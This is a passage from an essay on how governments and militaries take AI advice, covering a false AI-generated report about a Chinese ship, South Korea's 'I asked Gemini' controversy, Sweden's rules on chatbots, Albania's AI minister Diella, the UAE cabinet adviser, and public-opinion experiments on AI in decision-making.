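But the army belongs to the Communist Party, and the party's control of it has been a central doctrine since Mao. Party committees make major decisions in military units, political commissars share authority with commanders, and Xi has the final word as chairman of the Central Military Commission. A system that acted without permission would weaken this arrangement. The AI commander that researchers at a Chinese military college described in 2024 commanded forces only in computer war games.

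Xi might still welcome using AI to monitor his generals. Like Robert McNamara, he would gain a source of analysis that his officers did not control. Party control therefore seems likely to make Chinese leaders resist AI that takes decisions away from them but accept AI that takes decisions away from their subordinates. This is an inference from how the Party organises its army, and there is little public evidence of what Xi himself reads.

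Chinese experts have practical doubts too. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in 2024 and found authors worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. These articles are not orders, and their authors have to respect the party line. Still, they give an American president little reason to assume that Beijing has already handed decisions to machines. If each government assumes this about the other, both will remove checks to keep up with a rival that may have kept its own.

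### What the check depended on

The best argument against alarm over the false report is that people caught the mistake. The ship sailed on, nobody was hurt, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the episode "merely a misuse of resources". Human analysts also produce false reports. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none.

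The Yinhe dispute harmed relations with China, but it moved slowly enough for Beijing to deny the charge and for both sides to agree on an inspection. In 2026, armed personnel were preparing to board before anyone had rechecked the evidence. AI may not have made the intelligence worse than it was in 1993, but it allowed one analyst to produce a convincing report with very little help.

Someone first had to decide to check the report. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations. People might not double-check a false report about an Iranian truck the way they would an extraordinary claim about a Chinese ship.

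Catching the mistake also depended on time and skill. Officials had time to examine the report because boarding a ship takes preparation, and they still had the original intelligence. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with finding the mistake, although other accounts mention only "officials". If catching it took experience, similar mistakes could become harder to catch as those analysts retire. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more inclined to trust the tools, according to Știrile ProTV's Romanian article *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*.

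One success is also weak evidence that the checks are reliable. Even if they catch 95 per cent of false reports, at least one in a run of 14 will more likely than not get through. One of CNN's sources claimed that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but nobody has published a count, and any false reports that no one caught might still be taken for good intelligence.

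Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship report and the Minab strike, Gulf News reports. They want standards that ensure no circulated intelligence contains AI-generated errors. No agency could guarantee error-free intelligence, with or without AI, but the investigators could find out who ordered the second look at the ship report and why. The boarding may have been stopped only by luck, because one officer happened to be suspicious. But if military procedure required the second look, the Pentagon could require the same before other dangerous operations.

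## Public reaction when governments admit to using AI advice

The commanders who nearly boarded the Chinese ship apparently did not know they were acting on an AI's conclusion. But a few heads of government have told voters that they consult chatbots, and others have given an AI system a place in the cabinet. A leader who expects to lose votes by admitting to using AI advice can stop taking it or take it in secret.

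### South Korea and "I asked Gemini"

In October 2026 South Korea replaced its prosecutors' office with a Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and a separate service for bringing charges. By custom, the heads of investigative bodies had stayed away from cabinet meetings because they might have to investigate cabinet members. President Lee Jae Myung wanted them to attend. When Kim Ji-yong, the new agency's first chief, attended the meeting on 20 October, the opposition objected that this would compromise his independence.

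The next day Lee published a post on X headed "I asked Gemini", a reference to Google's AI model. UDN's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯 反對派：乾脆讓AI做總統* (2026) reproduces the text. The post cites the constitution, which makes the president head of the executive, and the Government Organization Act, under which he directs and supervises the heads of all central agencies. Another article of the Act lets heads of important agencies attend cabinet meetings and speak about their work. The post calls the argument for excluding the two chiefs from these meetings unconstitutional and "sophistry".

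Those articles suggest that Lee is allowed to invite the chiefs, but not that he should. The newspaper Hankyoreh made this point in an editorial quoted in Pressian's *청와대 "대통령이 AI에 물어 국정운영? 사실 호도·왜곡"*. Hankyoreh worried that people would doubt the investigators' neutrality if they repeatedly saw the investigators face the president as his subordinates. A chatbot asked only about the president's legal powers can cite every article correctly and still omit that concern.

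Lee had already made up his mind when he cited Gemini, so he was not deferring to it. He had been calling for the chiefs to attend since January, according to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026), and on 13 October he defended the idea in a televised cabinet meeting by citing the same Act. According to OhmyNews' *이 대통령 "중수청 지휘감독 포기는 탄핵사유이자 직무유기"*, he wrote in a later post that he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to make critics feel how far their claim departed from elementary logic and fact. An AI's answer suited that purpose because it seemed to come from outside Korean politics and anyone could ask the same question. Paul Pillar observed that intelligence can make a choice look like a necessity, and Lee used Gemini in the same way.

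He may not have expected much of a fuss. Two days before the post, he told reporters that social media was his "lifeline", according to The Korea Times' *President Lee to increase engagement through live broadcasts, social media* (2026). Before taking office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

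The opposition's attacks were somewhat inconsistent. Some politicians said that a chatbot's answer could never justify an act of government, and Lee Jun-seok of the small Reform Party asked why the country did not replace the president with Gemini. Others asked Gemini questions themselves. Yoon Sang-hyun of the People Power Party, the main opposition, cited an answer from Gemini at a parliamentary audit that regular attendance was inappropriate. His party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, asked it whether President Lee's criminal trials, halted since he became president, should resume, and reported the answer as "Of course they should resume".

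Na Kyung-won, also of the People Power Party, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". She shared an answer of her own, which warned that using the president's supervisory power to justify the chiefs' attendance could threaten their political neutrality. Both answers may be right, since Lee's concerns what the law permits and hers concerns a risk of acting on it. But her accusation is fair, because Lee posted the answer without the question.

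Lee could have settled the matter by publishing his exact wording and then asking Gemini his question, Na's question and a neutral one many times. Repetition would matter as much as wording because chatbots can respond differently even to identical questions, according to Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*.

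On 22 October Lee's office gave a narrower account of what he had done. Sung Ki-hong, his senior secretary for public relations, said Lee had used AI to find facts about the law, not to ask how to govern. 박's Newspim article *청와대, '李대통령 AI에 기대어 국정 운영' 보도 정면 반박..."사실 왜곡"* quotes him as adding that the age of portal searches had passed and the age of AI had come. Another official told reporters that the post did not copy Gemini's answer wholesale and that "unconstitutional" expressed Lee's own view, according to SBS's *청와대 "이 대통령, AI 팩트 찾는 도구로 쓴 것…국정 운영 주장 왜곡"*.

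This defence made Lee look less dependent on a chatbot, but it took away much of the post's force. The heading credited Gemini, and readers could not tell which sentences were the president's. If the harshest words were his, he had presented a partisan insult as the view of an apparently neutral machine. The office's treatment of Gemini as an everyday tool was also hard to defend, because it restricts generative AI in its own work for fear of leaks, according to Segye Ilbo's *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적*. That article argued that the problem was less Lee's use of AI than the weight he seemed to give its answer. Seoul Shinmun's *[사설] 제미나이에 국정 묻는 李 대통령, 여론 대응 위태위태하다* (2026) accepted his other posts that day as his usual way of communicating, but argued that this one went beyond common sense.

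It is much less clear that voters minded. Realmeter polled 2,517 people from 19 to 23 October and found Lee's approval down two points at 35.3 per cent, according to OhmyNews' *전화면접조사와 다른 ARS 조사, 이 대통령 국정지지율 35.3%*. Gallup Korea polled 1,001 people from 20 to 22 October and found it up one point at 40 per cent, according to OhmyNews' *이 대통령 국정지지율 7주 만에 40% 회복*. The two firms' results also differed among progressives, with Lee losing 5.6 points in one poll and gaining two in the other. A week later Gallup had him at 39 per cent, and OhmyNews' *이 대통령 국정지지율 39%, 서울 지역 긍정평가는 상승* lists housing, the economy and security as the main reasons people gave for disapproving of him.

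None of these changes is larger than chance could produce. Realmeter's margin of error was two points for a single poll, or about 2.8 points for a change between two polls. Gallup's margin for a change was about 4.4 points. A pollster would need some 4,600 people in each poll to distinguish a two-point fall from chance. Both firms also did some of their interviewing before Lee published the post. Realmeter mentioned his social media remarks and the row over the chiefs, but alongside a falling stock market, rising rents and North Korean threats. The row also did not depend on Gemini, since a civic group, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, had condemned the chiefs' attendance six days before the post. The polls rule out a collapse in Lee's support, but they can't show whether citing an AI lowered it by a point or two.

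### Sweden and the second opinion

In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, if only for a second opinion. Euronews' *Primeiro-ministro sueco usa IA para tomar decisões no governo* (2025) reports that his examples of what he asked included what others had done and whether the government should think exactly the opposite. He did not cite AI in support of any particular decision.

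If that is how he uses them, few advisory uses seem more harmless. He would be asking for the opposing case to find fault with his own view, unlike Lee, who published an answer to defend his. The newspaper Aftonbladet still accused Kristersson of succumbing to "the oligarchs' AI psychosis", according to Telegraf.news' *Премьер-министра Швеции обвинили в том, что он «поддался ИИ-психозу»*. Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI at Umeå University, said that a chatbot has no political opinion and only rephrases views from its training. She thought that relying on it for simple things would lead to overconfidence, and added that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT.

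Dignum's objection about overconfidence concerns how Kristersson's judgement will change over time, which nobody outside his office can observe. The objection about votes is weaker than it seems, because Swedes did not elect his civil servants either. Swedes can reasonably expect him to make the decisions himself and be able to explain them. His spokesman, Tom Samuelsson, responded to a separate worry about leaks, saying that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that Kristersson used them for general assessments.

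The worry about leaks led to new rules. According to Gulf News' *Sweden bans direct access to ChatGPT and Claude on government work computers*, the Government Offices, which support the prime minister and the ministries, blocked the web versions of both tools on work computers from 26 October 2026 because they had no agreements on how the companies would handle the data. Staff can use Microsoft's Copilot instead, and they can still reach both ChatGPT and Claude models through an approved platform, according to *ChatGPT-Sperre in Schweden und der Fall Schatten-KI*, a German analysis of the decision. Sweden has therefore changed how officials get AI advice but has not limited how far they or a prime minister may rely on it.

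### Trump's refusal, and the case for hiding

On 13 September 2026, reporters on Air Force One asked Donald Trump whether he had ever used AI. He said that he had, but when they asked what for, he replied "I don't wanna tell you that", according to The New Republic's *Trump Refuses to Say What Exactly He’s Using AI For*. The magazine found the refusal itself troubling, but it could not criticise a specific question and answer, as Na had done in Lee's case. Less than three weeks later, Time revealed Trump's session with Grok.

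Research on trust suggests that leaders could lose public trust by admitting they used AI advice, and lose more if someone else reveals it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people judged professors, managers, analysts and others who had used AI in their work. Participants trusted those who disclosed it less than those who did not. The effect was smaller, but still present, among participants with a favourable view of technology. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use. None of the experiments concerned a head of government, and reactions to one may depend largely on whether people already support that leader.

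Suppose that admitting to AI advice costs a leader a points of approval, that exposure by someone else costs b, and that the chance of exposure is x. Hiding then costs xb on average. If publishing a particular answer would also win him g points in an argument, he should publish it only when

g > a − xb.

Suppose a leader loses two points of approval by admitting that he used AI advice, and four if he hides it and is caught, which happens one time in four. Hiding it then loses him one point on average, one fewer than admitting it, so he will publish an AI answer only if the answer itself gains him more than one point. Voters will then see mostly answers that agree with their leaders, and may conclude that AI supports the government far more often than it does.

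The formula also shows that leaders might be more open if a law preserved prompts and gave someone outside the government access to them, because this would raise x. At a one-in-two chance of exposure, hiding hurts this leader as much as admitting, so he may as well admit. Public disapproval, however, raises a. A newspaper that mocks a prime minister for disclosing his chatbot use may therefore lead the next one to hide chatbot use rather than reduce it.

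Some American legislators have been more open than Trump. Senator Tommy Tuberville told the Washington Post that he asks ChatGPT about subjects such as Medicare during long drives, which sounds more like studying an issue than handing over a decision. One senator among a hundred can also be frank more easily than a president, because nobody suspects that his chatbot is running the country. Representative Anna Paulina Luna had to defend her staff after text from Claude accidentally appeared in a summary of an amendment to a defence bill, The Korea Times reports.

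### An AI minister in Albania and an AI adviser in the Emirates

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, advertised his government's use of AI. In September 2025 he appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, to remove corruption from government contracts. Corruption is among the main obstacles to Albania's entry into the European Union, so Rama had reason to publicize the appointment abroad as well as at home.

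Enio Kaso, who directs AI at the National Agency for Information Society, explains in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) that Diella began as a virtual assistant on the state's online portal. Its developers started work in late 2023, with support from Microsoft and technology from OpenAI. From April 2025 it could issue documents such as marriage certificates within seconds. This was useful, but producing a certificate from a register requires very little of the judgement a minister needs.

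Rama presented Diella to parliament as an avatar in folk costume. It gave a scripted speech from a screen while opposition members shouted. They objected that only a human can legally hold the office. The avatar acknowledged that it had no citizenship and described its lack of ambition or personal interests as an advantage. It also said that being called unconstitutional had "hurt", although its selling point was impartiality.

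The objection is stronger than it may look, because parliament can question a human minister and a court can punish one, and neither is possible with software. Albania's president dealt with this by decreeing that Rama was responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Kaso also insists that the person who accepts the system's suggestions remains responsible. Legally, then, Diella's appointment added to Rama's already considerable authority.

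In October 2025 Kaso said that the agency planned to use AI in four steps of procurement, including drafting contract terms, setting the criteria that bidders must meet and estimating the maximum price. An official would still approve each suggestion, but these steps can determine who wins before anyone opens a bid. Suppose that ten firms could build a road, but the draft requires experience of three similar projects and only two firms have it. Whoever sets that requirement eliminates eight firms before the official with formal authority over the award chooses between the other two.

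If officials routinely accept such drafts, real authority will move to the agency that runs the system. This could reduce corruption, since a firm would no longer gain by bribing the official who used to write the terms. It would also give the firm a reason to court the people who maintain the software, which is the sign of real authority that Aghion and Tirole suggest looking for. Publishing every draft with officials' changes would help show whether authority has moved. Kaso was describing plans. So far the post has done more to publicize reform than to carry it out, and no public evidence since then shows that Diella has changed the outcome of a major contract.

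The United Arab Emirates announced a larger role for AI and provoked less argument. In June 2025 Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, its prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, a role that carries no vote. The system would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies, analysing decisions as they were being made. The government does not appear to have published any advice the system has given the cabinet, or any case in which ministers changed a decision because of it.

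Giving the system a seat at the table would matter less than the rules for using its analysis, which the announcement does not settle. The analysis will probably have little effect if ministers receive it with forty other papers, but it will limit their discretion, even without a vote, if they have to answer it in writing before they decide. The person who chooses what the system analyses may gain the most, because they can present a critical report on a rival's project as the finding of a neutral machine.

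### What surveys and experiments find

In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested whether AI makes political decisions seem less legitimate. They randomly assigned 572 people to read about EU decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants then judged how much say citizens had, how acceptable the process was and how good the results would be.

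Participants tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. When politicians and AI decided together, participants thought citizens had less say than under politicians alone, but they rated the process and the results about the same. That is encouraging for leaders who keep AI advisory, but the experiment was small. If the three groups were of equal size, each had about 190 people. An experiment of that size would usually miss a difference of less than about 0.3 standard deviations, so involving AI could still have led to modestly lower ratings. Participants also judged an abstract arrangement in which nothing had gone wrong and no opposition politician was stirring up anger.

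*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a much larger survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate it was for the military to use AI in six ways, ranging from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

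Support was higher for uses that did not involve killing, and it fell as the AI acted more independently. Autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country, but opposition to it on principle did not carry over strongly to the other uses. The best predictor of support across the six uses was believing that AI benefits society, followed by a hawkish view of military force. People who saw greater risks in AI were also somewhat more supportive, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues expected. They suggest that some respondents may see a dangerous technology as one their own army needs.

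These results are encouraging for a president who wants AI to suggest options, since most people seem to object mainly when nobody controls the weapon. But a voter who approves of using AI to identify targets may still turn against a president whose forces hit a school because they relied on it. Ipsos also conducted the interviews in January 2026, before Americans had real strikes in the war with Iran to consider.

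Medicine offers a closer parallel to a leader who follows or overrides advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults judge a doctor whose choice of dose had harmed a patient. They varied whether an AI had recommended the standard dose or an unusual one, and whether the doctor had accepted the advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice less harshly than one who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, they showed no similar leniency toward a doctor who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose.

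In the earlier model of credit and blame, when advice agrees with normal practice, following it draws less blame relative to overriding it. That is another reason to expect more anger at a president who defies both his generals and an AI than at one who defies only the generals. But voters, unlike jurors judging one doctor on a fixed set of facts, decide whom to blame partly along party lines. It would be well worth running the same study with a president in place of the doctor.

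### Whether the penalty will last

Leaders may keep losing support whenever they visibly rely on AI, which would lead them to hide it. Or the reaction may fade as voters use AI more themselves, just as nobody now objects when a minister looks something up online. Sung relied on this second view when he compared Gemini with a search engine.

The Korean row gives each view some support. Opposition politicians clearly thought that mocking Lee for consulting a chatbot would appeal to voters. Yet within days several of them consulted the same chatbot and quoted its answers in public, so they probably did not think all use of AI was shameful. Perhaps Lee was embarrassed because he seemed to let a machine decide a contested question. If so, citing AI for facts could become ordinary while citing it for judgements remained politically damaging.

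Politicians already behave as if they expect this. Lee's office said he used AI only to check legal facts, Kristersson's spokesman spoke of general assessments, and Kaso said a human is always responsible for accepting Diella's suggestions. All three distanced AI from the decision. Some or all of these descriptions may be true, but a leader who did defer to AI would have good reason to give the same ones, so they are weak evidence of how much influence it has.

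Familiarity does not guarantee approval either. In the nine-country survey, support for military AI was linked to a belief in AI's benefits, and that belief could weaken among people who lose jobs to AI or see it cause a disaster. Search engines became ordinary without any party campaigning against them, but chatbots' owners have political loyalties. If voters associate a model with one party, consulting it could become acceptable to half the country and scandalous to the rest.

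Repeating the same experiment every year would show whether any loss of approval from consulting an AI lasts or fades. Researchers could describe a leader who makes a decision after consulting an AI, a human expert or nobody, and vary whether she follows the advice and whether things turn out well. The comparison with a human expert is important because voters may simply dislike leaders who seem to need help. Varying the leader's party would show whether people object to the AI or to the politician.

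Such a study would have to be large. Suppose about half of respondents approve of the leader, and the penalty falls from six points to three between two years. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about 8,700 people in each of the two groups they compare, in each year, or nearly 35,000 in all. This may explain why people arguing about public acceptance rely so heavily on anecdotes like Lee's post.

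Evidence from leaders' own behaviour would be easier to gather. If the penalty for admitting to AI advice is fading, leaders should mention such advice more often without prompting, including advice they rejected, and opponents should attack them for it less often. If the penalty persists, leaders should admit to using AI advice less often as elections approach, and the public should learn about it mainly from leaks and subpoenas. More frequent admissions alone would not show that the penalty is fading, since leaders might be disclosing only the advice they like.

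Rulers who do not face competitive elections have less to fear from admitting that they use AI advice. Mohammed bin Rashid could present an AI in the cabinet as proof of a modern state without an opposition leader asking why the country still needed him. An autocrat may also find AI useful when he takes unpopular measures, because blaming an apparently neutral analysis is safer than blaming a powerful relative or general. His danger comes from the people around him, who may doubt his strength and start to compete for control of the system if they come to think he cannot decide without it. He is therefore likely to advertise AI that serves the state but be much more secretive about AI that advises him personally.

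This will be hard to test with surveys. In the nine-country study, Chinese respondents' answers fitted the same broad pattern as those from the other countries, but people in China have reason to be careful when a stranger asks about the army. Promotions and dismissals may be more informative than polls. If officials in the Emirates lose their posts after the system criticises their projects, they will learn to take its analysis seriously, whatever the public thinks.
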